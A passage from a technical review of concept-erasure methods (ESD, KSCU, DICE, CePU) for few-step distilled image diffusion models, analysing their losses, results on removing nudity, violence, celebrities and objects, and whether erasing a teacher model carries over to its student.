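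Drift in the null prediction may not be the whole explanation either. A few-step model's first prediction is already a nearly finished picture, and Chen and colleagues used this fact to explain why ordinary negative prompts fail in such models. The same reasoning applies to ESD. Since x̂0 = z − σv, the ESD target can be rewritten as a target for the estimated clean picture:

x̂0_target = x̂0(∅) + η(x̂0(∅) − x̂0(c)).

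At η = 1, this is twice the unprompted picture minus the picture of the concept. In a slow model both are blurs at high noise. They share most of their content, and the sampler moves only a little way towards the result before it runs the network again. In a one-step student they are two sharp pictures that may also differ in pose, background and lighting. Suppose one entry of the latent belongs to a wall and has the value 0.2 in the unprompted picture and 0.8 in the nude one. Its target is −0.4, although the wall has nothing to do with nudity. The student therefore learns to draw a distorted mixture instead of a plausible harmless picture. This would happen even if distillation had trained the null prediction perfectly. (This too follows from the formulas and is not a published result.)

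The cosines need careful interpretation. Flux dev may not be Flux schnell's teacher, so 0.07 could partly reflect differences in their training. Ziv and Sharif give no baseline, such as the cosine between two slow models trained separately, so it is hard to tell how unusual 0.07 is. They also measured "nudity" on ordinary photographs with noise added. At low noise, such a latent still clearly shows a landscape or a building, and δ describes how the word "nudity" would change it. ESD normally trains on latents that the model generates from the concept prompt, where δ may behave differently.

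A rotated δ may still be the right direction for the student, even if the teacher's δ points elsewhere. Erasure has to change how the student responds to the concept's name, and the student's δ describes that response.

The erasure results are consistent with both sensitivity and rotation. The table repeats the reductions in the NudeNet rate on NSFW-1k from the previous section.

| Few-step model | Sensitivity to the latent, relative to the slower model | Cosine of δ | ESD, few-step / slower | EraseAnything, few-step / slower |
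|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux SCFM | 1.01 | 0.64 | 74% / 78% | 50% / 68% |
| SD3.5 Turbo | 1.81 | 0.30 | 53% / 66% | 7% / 39% |
| Flux schnell | 4.78 | 0.07 | 24% / 78% | 32% / 68% |

For both methods, the gap between the few-step model and the slower one widens from the first row to the last. But sensitivity and rotation increase together, so comparing these models cannot separate their effects. With only three models, even an unrelated measure would rank them in this order one time in six. The best evidence comes from Flux SCFM, which is no more sensitive than its teacher. EraseAnything still removes 18 percentage points less from it than from the teacher, so sensitivity cannot explain that difference. The rotation, the higher guidance scale or the smaller number of steps could each explain it.

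### Training at high noise

ESD uses on-policy latents, so it trains only at the noise levels that the model's own sampler visits. An evenly spaced 50-step sampler visits levels from 1.00 down to 0.02, and about half of them are below 0.5. A four-step sampler visits only 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Many flow-matching samplers also shift their schedule towards noise, and a common formula with a shift of 3 turns those four levels into 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5. With a one-step sampler, every training latent is pure noise.

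Ziv and Sharif point out that few-step models are most sensitive at these levels and that δ is most inflated there. Flux schnell's δ is about two to five times as long as Flux dev's, depending on the noise level, and the absolute gap is widest near pure noise. The ESD loss grows with the square of δ's length, so doubling the length quadruples a latent's contribution. The velocity form also lacks the low weight that the original noise form gives to latents near pure noise.

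Some erasure methods for slow models avoid the early, noisy steps. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* that early steps fix the layout of a picture and later ones add the details that identify a concept. Their method, KSCU, skips the first 15 of 50 steps when it erases nudity and the first 25 when it erases a style. It trains from there to the final step, and the starting point moves later as training goes on.

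Their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 varied the range of steps. The table gives the reduction in the number of body parts NudeNet detects in images generated from 931 sexual I2P prompts, and the FID on COCO prompts.

| Steps trained | ESD, nudity removed | ESD, FID | KSCU, nudity removed | KSCU, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.2% | 15.4 | 96.0% | 18.8 |
| First 70% | 90.4% | 69.7 | 91.1% | 15.6 |
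| Last 70% | 85.9% | 15.2 | 96.5% | 14.1 |
| Last 60% | not tested | not tested | 79.7% | 15.7 |

Training ESD on only the first 70% of steps ruined the images, which supports the warning about early steps. Training KSCU over that range did not cause the same damage, so the harm also depends on the rest of the method. Stopping KSCU before the final steps lowered its removal rate to 88.5%, because the model could then restore the concept during those steps.

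A few-step student has far fewer steps to choose from. Step 15 of 50 corresponds to a timestep of about 700 on Stable Diffusion's scale, which runs from 0 (clean) to 999 (pure noise). The standard four-step sampler for latent consistency models uses timesteps 999, 759, 499 and 259, so only the last two fall within KSCU's range, and a one-step sampler has none. Patel and colleagues measured the LPIPS distance between the picture at each step and the final one, and found that it fell slowly in DreamShaper but steeply in its latent consistency version. Much of the student's picture is therefore already settled by timestep 499. The main KSCU experiments use only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, so this remains a prediction about few-step models.

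Another experiment in the KSCU paper suggests that the first step matters most in a student. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a naked woman and then dropped the prompt partway through. Explicit nudity could still appear when only the first five of 50 steps used the prompt. They explain this by writing the null prediction as an average over all concepts c′, weighted by how probable each one is given the latent:

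ε(∅) = Σ p(c′|z)·ε(c′).

Once a latent shows a nude figure, the null prediction still produces one. The concept and null predictions are then nearly the same, so δ is short and the ESD target contains little that would remove the nudity. This is in tension with the paper's claim that identifying details are out of reach in early steps, but it agrees with Lu and colleagues' experiment, in which ten early steps from the original model brought back erased concepts.

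In a few-step student, the latent may reach this state after a single step. Most of the useful signal for erasure would then lie at or near pure noise, where the student is easiest to damage. Training at high noise would therefore be both necessary and risky, especially since the student's sampler uses those noise levels for every image it generates.

An ablation by Ziv and Sharif fits this account fairly well. In their erasure method, they replaced latents spread evenly over all noise levels with on-policy ones. This lowered the NudeNet rate on SD3.5 Turbo (from 3.2% to 2.7%) and Flux SCFM (from 5.3% to 1.3%), but raised it on Flux schnell (from 4.6% to 8.0%). Image quality fell on all three. The concentration at high noise therefore explains the drop in image quality better than the leftover nudity. The swap changed both the noise levels and how the latents were made, so it does not show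 which was responsible.

### A mismatched error measure

Patel and colleagues question the way erasure methods measure error. Their argument concerns preference training, the approach behind DUO and SafetyDPO, which starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO). The program takes a safe picture and an unsafe one, adds noise x1 to each, and has the model predict that noise under the concept prompt. For each picture it compares the model's error with that of a frozen reference copy:

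Δ = ‖x1 − x̂1‖² − ‖x1 − x̂1_ref‖².

Training lowers Δ for the safe picture relative to the unsafe one. This assumes that the error in the noise reflects the error in the picture. In an ordinary noise-predicting model it does, because z = a·x0 + b·x1 gives

‖x0 − x̂0‖² = (b²/a²)·‖x1 − x̂1‖².

A latent consistency model returns something slightly different. Its output is a blend of the noisy latent and the usual estimate of the clean picture:

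f = c_skip·z + c_out·x̂0.

Patel and colleagues prove that the error in the model's output f is proportional to the error in the predicted noise when the skip coefficient c_skip is 0 and the output coefficient c_out is 1. At zero noise, however, c_skip must be 1 and c_out must be 0 so that the model returns a clean latent unchanged. Patel and colleagues write that the values assumed in their proof may not always hold, and conclude that noise error is a poor guide for few-step models.

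They do not report how far the coefficients are from 0 and 1. The Diffusers library, whose implementations they use, sets them by default to

c_skip = 0.25 / ((10t)² + 0.25), c_out = 10t / √((10t)² + 0.25),

where t is the timestep from 0 to 999. At the four steps of the standard sampler, and at t = 1 for comparison, these formulas and Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule give the following values.

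| Timestep t | c_skip | 1 − c_out | b²/a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.000000003 | 0.000000001 | 214 |
| 759 | 0.000000004 | 0.000000002 | 18 |
| 499 | 0.00000001 | 0.000000005 | 2.6 |
| 259 | 0.00000004 | 0.00000002 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 | 0.002 |

At every step the sampler uses, the coefficients equal 0 and 1 to at least seven decimal places. Even without the factor of 10 in the formulas, c_skip at timestep 259 would be only about 0.000004. The blend matters only when the latent is almost clean, so this mismatch explains almost nothing about erasure in these models.

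The argument applies even less to ESD. The ESD loss compares predictions made from the same z, so the c_skip·z term cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another. The argument also does not apply to SD Turbo, which Patel and colleagues tested too, because that model comes from adversarial distillation and has no skip coefficient.

The last column of the table shows a much larger distortion. The factor b²/a² is about 400 times as large at timestep 999 as at 259, so measuring error in the noise gives a mistake in the clean picture about 400 times less weight at the first step than at the last. Slow models have the same imbalance, but it could do more harm in a student whose first step determines most of the picture. Measuring error directly in the clean picture would remove this imbalance and any effect of the coefficients. Patel and colleagues tried that on SD Turbo, but in the example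 they show, it still erased poorly. They attribute this to the loss not making the model's predictions agree at neighbouring noise levels, as their own loss does.

Noise error is also more effective than the argument implies. Plain DPO, which relies on it, removed 92% of nudity detections from DreamShaper LCM v8 and 93% from SD Turbo. It did worse on Angelina Jolie in DreamShaper LCM v7, where a face recogniser still identified her in 25% of pictures, down from 80% before erasure. With the consistency-based replacement, the recogniser identified her in 19%. The algebra predicts almost no difference at the timesteps the models use, so the case for replacing noise error depends on test results like these.

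## Erasure objectives rebuilt for few-step models

Two methods from 2026, DICE and CePU, adapt erasure to few-step students. Both edit the finished student, so a developer needs neither the teacher nor a new distillation run for each concept. DICE, from Ziv and Sharif, keeps the ESD loss but changes the latents used for training and the loss that protects other images. CePU, from Patel and colleagues, replaces the ESD loss with training on pairs of unwanted and acceptable images.

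### DICE: the ESD loss on different latents

DICE stands for Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure. It trains a LoRA on a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_ESD + λ₁L_attn + λ₂L_gen.

L_ESD is the velocity form of the ESD loss, L_attn is EraseAnything's penalty on attention to the concept's name, and L_gen protects the model's other abilities. Ziv and Sharif keep the ESD loss even though they found that a student's concept direction can point far away from the slower model's. They argue that the direction still carries a useful signal and that the damage comes from the conditions under which training applies it. The attention penalty doesn't use the concept direction, so it can help where that direction is poor.

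Each training step runs as follows:

1. The frozen student generates a finished latent x0 from the concept prompt.
2. The program draws σ uniformly between 0 and 1 and adds Gaussian noise x1 to get z = (1 − σ)x0 + σx1.
3. It computes the three losses at z and updates the LoRA.

Ordinary ESD would train a four-step student only at the few, mostly high, noise levels its sampler visits. DICE covers the whole range, and half of its latents have σ below 0.5. This should make the edit gentler. At pure noise, the ESD target for a student mixes two different finished pictures. At σ = 0.3, the latent already fixes the pose and background, so the concept and null predictions agree about most of the picture and the target changes less of it. However, the latent also already shows a nude figure, which the null prediction may simply complete, leaving a weaker signal for erasure. (This account follows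 from the formulas and is not a published result.)

Ziv and Sharif also argue that their latents resemble those used in distillation, which lie on the straight line between an image and noise. Sun and colleagues likewise describe most few-step distillation as off-policy, but chose on-policy latents for FlowErase-OPD because these give the student a training signal at every step of its own sampling runs. They ran Flux schnell for 12 steps, so their results don't show which choice is better with four steps.

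### A preservation loss that starts at zero

Many erasure methods for flow models protect other pictures with the flow-matching loss. DICE replaces it with the distance from the frozen student:

L_FM = ‖v(z, c) − (x1 − x0)‖², L_gen = ‖v(z, c) − v\*(z, c)‖².

Before the first update, the edited model and the frozen student are identical, so L_gen and its gradient are exactly zero. They grow only as the other two losses change the edited model. L_FM starts well above zero, and in a few-step student its gradient moves the model away from the behavior it learned through distillation.

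If one entry of a latent at σ = 1 has a noise value of 0.5, and the finished picture is equally likely to have 0 or 1 there, the flow-matching target x1 − x0 is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. A slow model predicts the average, 0. Its loss is 0.25 either way, and the two gradients cancel because they point in opposite directions. A one-step student must produce a single picture, so it might predict −0.5, which corresponds to a picture value of 1. Its flow-matching loss is then 0 if the training picture has 1 there and 1 if it has 0. The average gradient pulls the prediction towards 0, which brings back the blur that distillation removed. With L_gen, the target is −0.5, the same as the prediction, so the prediction doesn't change.

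The published formula has a weakness, however. L_gen uses the same latent and the same concept prompt as the ESD loss, so the two losses set different targets for one prediction. Leaving the attention penalty aside, their weighted sum is smallest at

v = v\*(z, c) − (1 + η)/(1 + λ₂) · δ\*.

With η = 1 and λ₂ = 1, the target is the null prediction, as in SDD. With λ₂ = 3, it is only halfway from the concept prediction to the null prediction. The formulas also imply that, if the program follows them, L_gen acts much like a lower η and protects other prompts only indirectly, by limiting how far the shared weights move. Ziv and Sharif do not give a value for λ₂ or list any harmless prompts for this loss.

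The LoRA has rank 256 and covers the query, key, value and output weights of the joint-attention layers, for both text and image. For nudity, the concept prompt is "a nude woman" and the attention penalty targets the word "nude". The prompt for SD3.5 Turbo is more explicit because that makes the model produce more nudity. With η = 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, training takes 100 steps, or about five minutes on one H100 GPU.

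### Results for DICE

The table compares each student before and after DICE at four steps, using the NSFW-1k prompts for the unsafe rates.

| Student | NudeNet | NudeNet, any of five | SD-Checker | SD-Checker, any of five | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 32.3% → 3.2% | 58.7% → 12.3% | 66.5% → 43.1% | 86.7% → 75.3% | 0.2874 → 0.2830 |
| Flux schnell | 23.5% → 4.6% | 51.9% → 17.0% | 56.2% → 26.9% | 80.2% → 56.8% | 0.2909 → 0.2887 |
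| Flux SCFM | 32.8% → 5.3% | 63.9% → 18.9% | 70.7% → 42.2% | 90.2% → 75.9% | 0.2781 → 0.2774 |

With DICE, NudeNet flagged 90% fewer pictures on SD3.5 Turbo, 81% fewer on Flux schnell and 84% fewer on Flux SCFM. EraseAnything, the best earlier method on Flux schnell, left 16.1% of pictures flagged. Adversarial prompts still succeed against DICE at substantial rates.

DICE's advantage over plain ESD is large on SD3.5 Turbo and Flux schnell but small on Flux SCFM, the student closest to its teacher, where ESD alone reduced the NudeNet rate by 74%. On the milder I2P prompts, ESD did slightly better than DICE on Flux SCFM. NudeNet flagged 1.75% of pictures with ESD and 1.84% with DICE, and SD-Checker flagged 10.1% and 11.0%. This fits the idea that DICE corrects problems that stronger distillation causes. But Ziv and Sharif did not run DICE on the slow models, so it could simply be a stronger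 method that would also beat ESD on them.

DICE also did best on violence, reducing the share of pictures that Q16 flagged from between 56% and 60% to 22.2% on SD3.5 Turbo, 31.7% on Flux schnell and 37.8% on Flux SCFM. EraseAnything came close on Flux schnell, at 35.6%. Both methods use the attention penalty and beat plain ESD on all three students, so the penalty may matter more for violence than the new latents do.

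The evidence on image quality is less complete. At one step, the HPSv2 score of SD3.5 Turbo fell by 0.0126, nearly three times the drop at four steps. Ziv and Sharif measured unsafe rates only at four steps, so the one-step rates after DICE are unknown. On COCO prompts, FID improved for all three students (from 18.6 to 16.3 for Flux schnell), but image-prompt similarity fell slightly for each, so the better FID doesn't mean that the edit left harmless images unchanged.

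### Why the detectors disagree

Before erasure, SD-Checker flagged about twice as many of SD3.5 Turbo's images as NudeNet did. After erasure with DICE, it flagged 13 times as many as NudeNet, so at least 39% of the edited model's images triggered SD-Checker but not NudeNet.

Much of this gap may consist of sexual pictures without exposed body parts. Ziv and Sharif count only five kinds of exposed part in NudeNet's output, so a picture can pass if underwear or a sheet covers them. SD-Checker assesses the whole picture, so a suggestive pose can trigger it. DICE trains on the word "nude", so it may remove nudity but leave other sexual content. The I2P results on SD3.5 Turbo also fit this explanation, as DICE cut the NudeNet rate from 4.5% to 1.2% but the SD-Checker rate only from 14.0% to 12.0%.

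The detectors may also be making mistakes. NudeNet might miss bodies that erasure has distorted, and SD-Checker might flag harmless pictures. Ziv and Sharif cite earlier work in which both detectors agreed with human raters, but that work did not examine pictures from these edited models. They used no human raters themselves, to avoid exposing them to explicit pictures. The NudeNet figures are somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants to prevent exposed body parts, but one who wants to prevent sexual pictures in general should assume that a large share remains.

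### The ablation

Ziv and Sharif reversed DICE's two changes one at a time. One variant uses on-policy latents, and the other uses the flow-matching loss for preservation.

| Student | Variant | NudeNet | SD-Checker | HPSv2, 4 steps | HPSv2, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | full DICE | 3.2% | 43.1% | 0.2830 | 0.2425 |
| | on-policy latents | 2.7% | 23.4% | 0.2652 | 0.2219 |
| | flow-matching loss | 12.5% | 52.7% | 0.2772 | 0.2317 |
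| Flux schnell | full DICE | 4.6% | 26.9% | 0.2887 | 0.2838 |
| | on-policy latents | 8.0% | 27.9% | 0.2794 | 0.2811 |
| | flow-matching loss | 10.3% | 38.5% | 0.2884 | 0.2831 |
| Flux SCFM | full DICE | 5.3% | 42.2% | 0.2774 | 0.2194 |
| | on-policy latents | 1.3% | 17.4% | 0.2650 | 0.2056 |
| | flow-matching loss | 6.0% | 45.3% | 0.2753 | 0.2185 |

With on-policy latents, erasure improved on two of the three students, but the pictures became visibly worse. The improvement is largest when measured with SD-Checker, and some of it may come from pictures too damaged to show anything clearly.

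Plain ESD also uses on-policy latents, but it lowered SD3.5 Turbo's HPSv2 score by only 0.003, compared with 0.022 for the on-policy version of DICE. DICE's loss of quality must therefore also depend on its other settings, perhaps its large LoRA.

Replacing L_gen with the flow-matching loss mainly harmed erasure, although the change was meant to protect quality. On Flux schnell, the NudeNet rate more than doubled while the HPSv2 score hardly changed. Erasure may have suffered because x0 is a picture of the concept, so a flow-matching loss on it trains the model to draw what the ESD loss is removing. L_gen also opposes the edit, but its gradient is zero at the start.

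The ablation doesn't vary the attention penalty, the LoRA's size or the choice of layers, so any of these could account for part of DICE's lead over ESD. The comparison also omits GEM, FlowErase-RL and other recent methods for flow models. The conference reviewers noted, in a report published with the paper, that comparisons with such methods would strengthen its claims.

### Learning from pairs of pictures

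CePU, short for Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning, belongs to a family of methods that show the model what to draw as well as what to avoid. They build on DPO, which researchers developed for language models. Each training example contains two outputs, one preferred to the other. DPO measures how much more likely the edited model makes an output than a frozen copy does,

l = log(p / p\*),

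and trains the model to raise l for the preferred output relative to the other:

L_DPO = −log sig(β(l⁺ − l⁻)).

Here sig is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how soon the push fades.

An image generator cannot easily compute these probabilities, so Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2024) replaces l with −Δ, where Δ is the edited model's noise error minus the frozen copy's. The loss becomes −log sig(−β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)). At the start, both values of Δ are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β = 100 and training lowers Δ⁺ to −0.01 and raises Δ⁻ to 0.01, the loss falls to 0.13 and the factor that multiplies the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.12. With β = 1,000, a tenth of that separation would have the same effect, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

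For erasure, both pictures go with the prompt for the unwanted concept, so the model learns to answer that prompt with the acceptable picture.

Patel and colleagues make the pairs with SDEdit, an image-editing method. The few-step model first generates a picture containing the unwanted concept. They then add noise to it at 60% strength and denoise it with a prompt that omits the concept, replacing "Angelina Jolie" with "a woman", for example. The pose and background stay roughly the same, so the difference between the two pictures is mostly the concept itself, which is not true of the two predictions that ESD compares at high noise. Patel and colleagues used 64 prompts for each celebrity and 800 for nudity.

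### From noise error to consistency error

CePU's main change is in how it measures error. For each picture x0 in a pair:

1. The program draws noise x1 and a timestep t on Stable Diffusion's scale from 0 to 999, and sets a second timestep s = t − 20.
2. It adds the same noise to x0 at both timesteps, which gives z_t and the slightly cleaner z_s.
3. The edited model estimates the finished picture from each latent, using the prompt for the unwanted concept. The consistency error is the squared distance between the two estimates, ‖f(z_t) − f(z_s)‖². The estimate from z_s serves as a fixed target, so gradients flow only through the one from z_t.
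4. The program subtracts the frozen copy's consistency error to get Δ_C.

The loss is the same as before, with Δ_C in place of Δ:

L_pref = −log sig(−β(Δ_C⁺ − Δ_C⁻)).

Training lowers the consistency error for acceptable pictures relative to unwanted ones. The argument is that a few-step model needs its estimates to agree across noise levels because it makes large jumps between levels. A loss based on this agreement should preserve it for acceptable pictures and break it for unwanted ones.

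A retention loss protects other pictures. It takes the acceptable picture with its acceptable prompt c⁺ and compares the edited model's estimate at t with the frozen copy's at s:

L_ret = ‖f(z_t⁺, c⁺) − f\*(z_s⁺, c⁺)‖².

The total loss is L_pref + λL_ret, with λ = 100 for celebrities and 10 for nudity. Unlike DICE's L_gen, L_ret starts slightly above zero, because even the frozen copy gives somewhat different estimates at the two timesteps. It also uses an acceptable prompt, so it doesn't directly oppose the erasure.

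### What the derivation drops

Patel and colleagues derive their loss from the probability ratio in DPO, under the assumption that the finished picture follows a Gaussian distribution around the model's estimate. The ratio then depends on the squared error of that estimate. Divide the range from 0 to t into m steps, and let d_j be the change in the estimate over step j. At zero noise the estimate is x0 itself, so the changes add up to the whole error:

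f(z_t) − x0 = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m.

Squaring both sides gives two kinds of term:

‖f(z_t) − x0‖² = Σ‖d_j‖² + 2Σ d_j·d_k, where the last sum runs over all pairs j < k.

CePU keeps only the squares, which are the consistency errors. Each product needs estimates from two separate parts of the noise range, so one pair of neighbouring timesteps is not enough to compute it. With timesteps spaced 20 apart on a scale of 1,000, there are up to 50 squares and 1,225 products.

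Leaving out the products can reverse the sign of the result, as Patel and colleagues show with a two-step example. The edited model's changes are 1 and −1, which cancel, so its estimate is perfect. The frozen copy's changes are 0 and 1, so its estimate is off by 1. With a variance of 1, the exact value of l is +½, meaning that the edited model makes the picture more likely. The shortened formula uses only the squares, which add up to 2 for the edited model and 1 for the frozen copy, so it gives −½. The two formulas are guaranteed to agree in sign only when the products contribute less than the squares. Patel and colleagues accept this and call their reward a heuristic, which they justify with test results.

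The gap matters most for removing the concept, because raising the consistency error need not make an unwanted picture less likely. The squares can be large while the total error stays small, because the changes can cancel, as they do in the example. Lowering the consistency error does make an acceptable picture more likely, since the total error must be small if all the squares are small.

The algebra is also not specific to few-step models. Every noise-predicting model returns a clean latent unchanged at zero noise, because the formula (z − b·x̂1)/a has a = 1 and b = 0 there, so the same derivation would hold for Stable Diffusion 1.4. This makes it less surprising that the method also works on SD Turbo, which is adversarially distilled, but the evidence that it suits few-step models in particular has to come from the experiments.

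### Results for CePU

CePU trains a rank-32 LoRA outside the cross-attention layers for 500 iterations, which takes about 15 minutes on an A5000 GPU. All tests in this part use four sampling steps unless stated otherwise.

For celebrities, each cell gives the share of pictures in which a face recogniser identified the erased person, followed by the average share for four other people.

| Erased person, DreamShaper LCM version | Unedited | SafetyDPO | FADE (fine-grained) | CePU |
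|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelina Jolie, v8 | 61% / 68% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 23% | 0% / 55% |
| Brad Pitt, v8 | 58% / 68% | 2% / 47% | 0% / 40% | 0% / 59% |
| Angelina Jolie, v7 | 80% / 69% | 34% / 54% | 0% / 43% | 19% / 50% |
| Brad Pitt, v7 | 63% / 69% | 19% / 56% | 0% / 48% | 8% / 57% |

On v8, CePU removed both people completely and affected the others least. On v7, it left Jolie recognisable in 12 of 64 pictures, while FADE removed her completely and affected the others only a little more. Patel and colleagues combine removal and preservation in a harmonic mean, which puts CePU first in all four tests, though for Jolie on v7 it beat FADE by only 61.6 to 60.5. A developer who must remove a person might still choose FADE. But CePU changed harmless pictures less, with an LPIPS of 0.016–0.029 against 0.055–0.078 for FADE.

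For nudity, the table lists the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected across I2P and five sets of attack prompts, and the LPIPS on harmless prompts.

| Method | DreamShaper LCM v8, detections | LPIPS | SD Turbo, detections | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,120 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
| DPO | 260 | 0.077 | 60 | 0.157 |
| DUO | 301 | 0.054 | 98 | 0.084 |
| PSO | 158 | 0.107 | 143 | 0.090 |
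| SafetyDPO | 217 | 0.101 | 16 | 0.137 |
| CePU | 130 | 0.083 | 6 | 0.079 |

PSO (pairwise sample optimisation) is a preference method for few-step models that Patel and colleagues adapted to erasure. On SD Turbo, CePU beat the other preference methods on both measures. On DreamShaper LCM, it removed more than the other preference methods, but DPO and DUO changed harmless pictures less. Fine-grained FADE left only 57 detections on DreamShaper LCM, but its LPIPS was 0.41. The I2P prompts account for 4 of CePU's 130 remaining detections on DreamShaper LCM and 3 of its 6 on SD Turbo. Patel and colleagues report that erasure on SD Turbo remained effective at one and two steps.

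Plain DPO lacks both the consistency error and the retention loss, so these tables do not show how much of the improvement over it comes from the consistency error. The retention loss has a strong influence, since higher values of λ preserved more and erased less.

Objects need a different loss because a church or a golf ball has no obvious acceptable counterpart. For objects, CePU drops the preferred picture and only raises the consistency error for pictures of the object, while the retention loss trains on pictures of the other classes. The table averages results from ten edits of DreamShaper LCM v8, each erasing one class.

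| Method | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 62.2% | 0 |
| FADE (fine-grained) | 0.1% | 59.3% | 0.121 |
| DUO | 14.5% | 61.7% | 0.063 |
| PSO | 33.8% | 64.0% | 0.134 |
| SafetyDPO | 17.5% | 59.4% | 0.236 |
| CePU | 0% | 60.9% | 0.090 |

CePU was the only method to remove every class completely, although DUO preserved the other classes slightly better. The preservation test is fairly easy because it measures the same nine classes that the retention loss protects during training. Patel and colleagues also erased German shepherds and tested five related breeds. Their average recognition fell from 79.0% to 77.8% with CePU and to 75.3% with FADE.

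### DICE and CePU side by side

| | DICE | CePU |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer supplies | a concept prompt and a key word | prompts for 64 pairs (a person) or 800 pairs (nudity), or 90 pictures per object class |
| Students tested | SD3.5 Turbo, Flux schnell, Flux SCFM | SD Turbo, DreamShaper LCM v7 and v8 |
| Network predicts | velocity | noise |
| Concepts tested | nudity, violence | nudity, two celebrities, objects |
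| Training | 100 steps, about 5 minutes on an H100 | 500 steps, about 15 minutes on an A5000 |
| Measure of nudity | share of pictures flagged | number of exposed body parts |
| Measure of quality | HPSv2, FID, CLIP score | LPIPS, CLIP score |

The DICE and CePU papers do not test each other's methods and have no student model in common. Both use NudeNet on I2P, where DICE lowered the share of flagged pictures by 69–74% and CePU lowered the number of detections by 99%. CePU is not necessarily the stronger method, because the two measures differ and the students in its tests seem easier to edit. ESD on all layers removed 95% of I2P detections from one of those students, DreamShaper LCM v8, whereas ESD lowered the I2P rate by only 38% on Flux schnell.

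DICE and CePU are probably not the only erasure methods suited to few-step models. Ziv and Sharif believed DICE was the first designed for them, but minimalist erasure, which appeared in 2025, already trained through every step of Flux schnell's sampler. Training this way takes the least compute when there are few steps.

A direct comparison of CePU and DICE looks feasible. CePU's loss requires only an estimate of the clean image at two noise levels, which a velocity model gives as z − σv, so the loss could run on Flux schnell. DICE's latents and preservation loss would work on SD Turbo after converting velocity to noise, but its attention penalty would have to act on cross-attention instead of joint attention.

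## Whether erasing the teacher carries over to the student

DICE and CePU edit a student that has already been distilled. A developer who also has the teacher's weights can remove the concept earlier, either from the teacher or during distillation, but needs to know how much of that erasure will carry over to the student. Two experiments test this directly, and their results seem at first to conflict.

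### Four orders of work

| Order | What the developer needs | To remove another concept later |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the teacher, then distil it | the teacher's weights and a distillation run | another distillation run |
| Distil, then erase the student | the student's weights | another short edit |
| Train an erasure LoRA on the teacher, then load it onto the student | the teacher's weights, a student of the same shape, a LoRA-based erasure method | another short edit |
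| Forget during distillation | the teacher's weights and a distillation loss that includes forgetting | another distillation run |

Patel and colleagues cite a distillation run by Yin and colleagues that used 72 A100 GPUs for 36 hours, about 2,600 GPU-hours in all, whereas many erasure edits take minutes. For a company that is about to distil a model anyway, erasing the teacher first adds only those minutes, and one run can serve every concept erased beforehand. Anyone who wants to remove another concept this way after release has to distil the model again.

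People outside the company that developed a model often can't choose whether to erase a concept before or after distillation. If they don't have access to the teacher, as with Flux schnell, they can only edit the student.

### What a student can inherit

An erasure can reach the student through its starting weights and through the outputs it learns to imitate.

Most students in these experiments start from the erased teacher's weights, so before the first update they respond to the concept's name exactly as the teacher does. If no training prompt mentions the concept, the distillation loss doesn't maintain that response, and updates for other prompts can alter it because they change the same weights. In language models, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) found that distilling an unlearned model makes the removed ability harder to retrain. But the student in that study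 started from random weights, whereas an image student usually starts from weights in which the concept may survive.

If the training prompts include the concept, the student learns the teacher's erased response directly. Sun and colleagues' merged model is an example, although its distillation did not reduce the number of steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it generated almost exactly as much nudity as its ESD teacher.

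Most few-step students imitate a guided teacher, so guidance multiplies whatever the erasure left behind. Suppose erasure changes the teacher's concept direction from δ to rδ and leaves the null prediction alone. Then r is 1 before erasure, 0 if the teacher treats the concept's name as an empty prompt, and −η if ESD reaches its target. The student learns

v(c) = v(∅) + ωr·δ.

In the two-number example from earlier sections, v(∅) is (1, 0) and δ is (0.4, 0.3). With ω = 3.5 and r = −1, the student learns (−0.4, −1.05), so the full push away from the concept ends up in its weights. With r = 0.3, it learns (1.42, 0.32), which is almost exactly what the original model predicted for the concept without guidance, (1.4, 0.3). An erasure that removes 70% of the concept direction can therefore still leave a recognisable concept. (This follows from the formulas and is not a published result.)

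The teacher's sampler applies the same multiplication, so the student does no worse at the same guidance scale, but it does worse at a scale higher than the one the developer used to test the teacher.

### How the concept could come back

Real training pictures matter more for some distillation methods than for others. Consistency distillation and SCFM use them only as inputs for the teacher. A nude photograph with a little noise added still shows a nude figure, so an erased teacher may complete it, and the student then learns this existing weakness from the teacher.

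Adversarial diffusion distillation could restore a concept that the teacher no longer generates. Its discriminator is trained to tell the student's pictures from real ones. If the real ones include nude photographs and the student generates clothed figures for their captions, the discriminator can use that difference. The adversarial loss then trains the student to generate nudity, even though the teacher loss discourages it. The developer needs the discriminator for most of the picture quality, but can remove such photographs from the training set.

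LADD trains the student on teacher-generated latents rather than real images. This is safe if the teacher generates them after the erasure. A developer who reused earlier latents to save time would train the student on the erased concept again.

The concept could also return through an acceleration module. SCFM stores everything that makes the student fast in a LoRA, which someone could train on the original teacher and later load onto an erased one. With W for the teacher's weights, E for the erasure edit and F for the acceleration edit, the result is

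W + E + F.

F comes from a model that still drew the concept, so it might counteract E. The order of addition doesn't matter, so loading the teacher's erasure LoRA onto the finished student gives exactly the same weights, and one experiment can test both methods.

Finally, sampling can reintroduce the original model. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) run the first of four steps on the slow SDXL and the other three on a fast student. They do this to increase variety, since few-step students tend to produce similar pictures from different noise. On COCO prompts, the mixture had a better FID (10.8) than the student alone (15.5) or SDXL with 50 steps (12.7). It also took no longer than the student, at 0.64 seconds per picture, so developers have a good reason to adopt it. But if the student is erased and SDXL is not, the first step comes from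 a model that still generates the concept. Lu and colleagues restored erased concepts with ten early steps, which cover about the same share of the schedule as one step of four. Gandikota and Bau did not test the mixture with an erased student.

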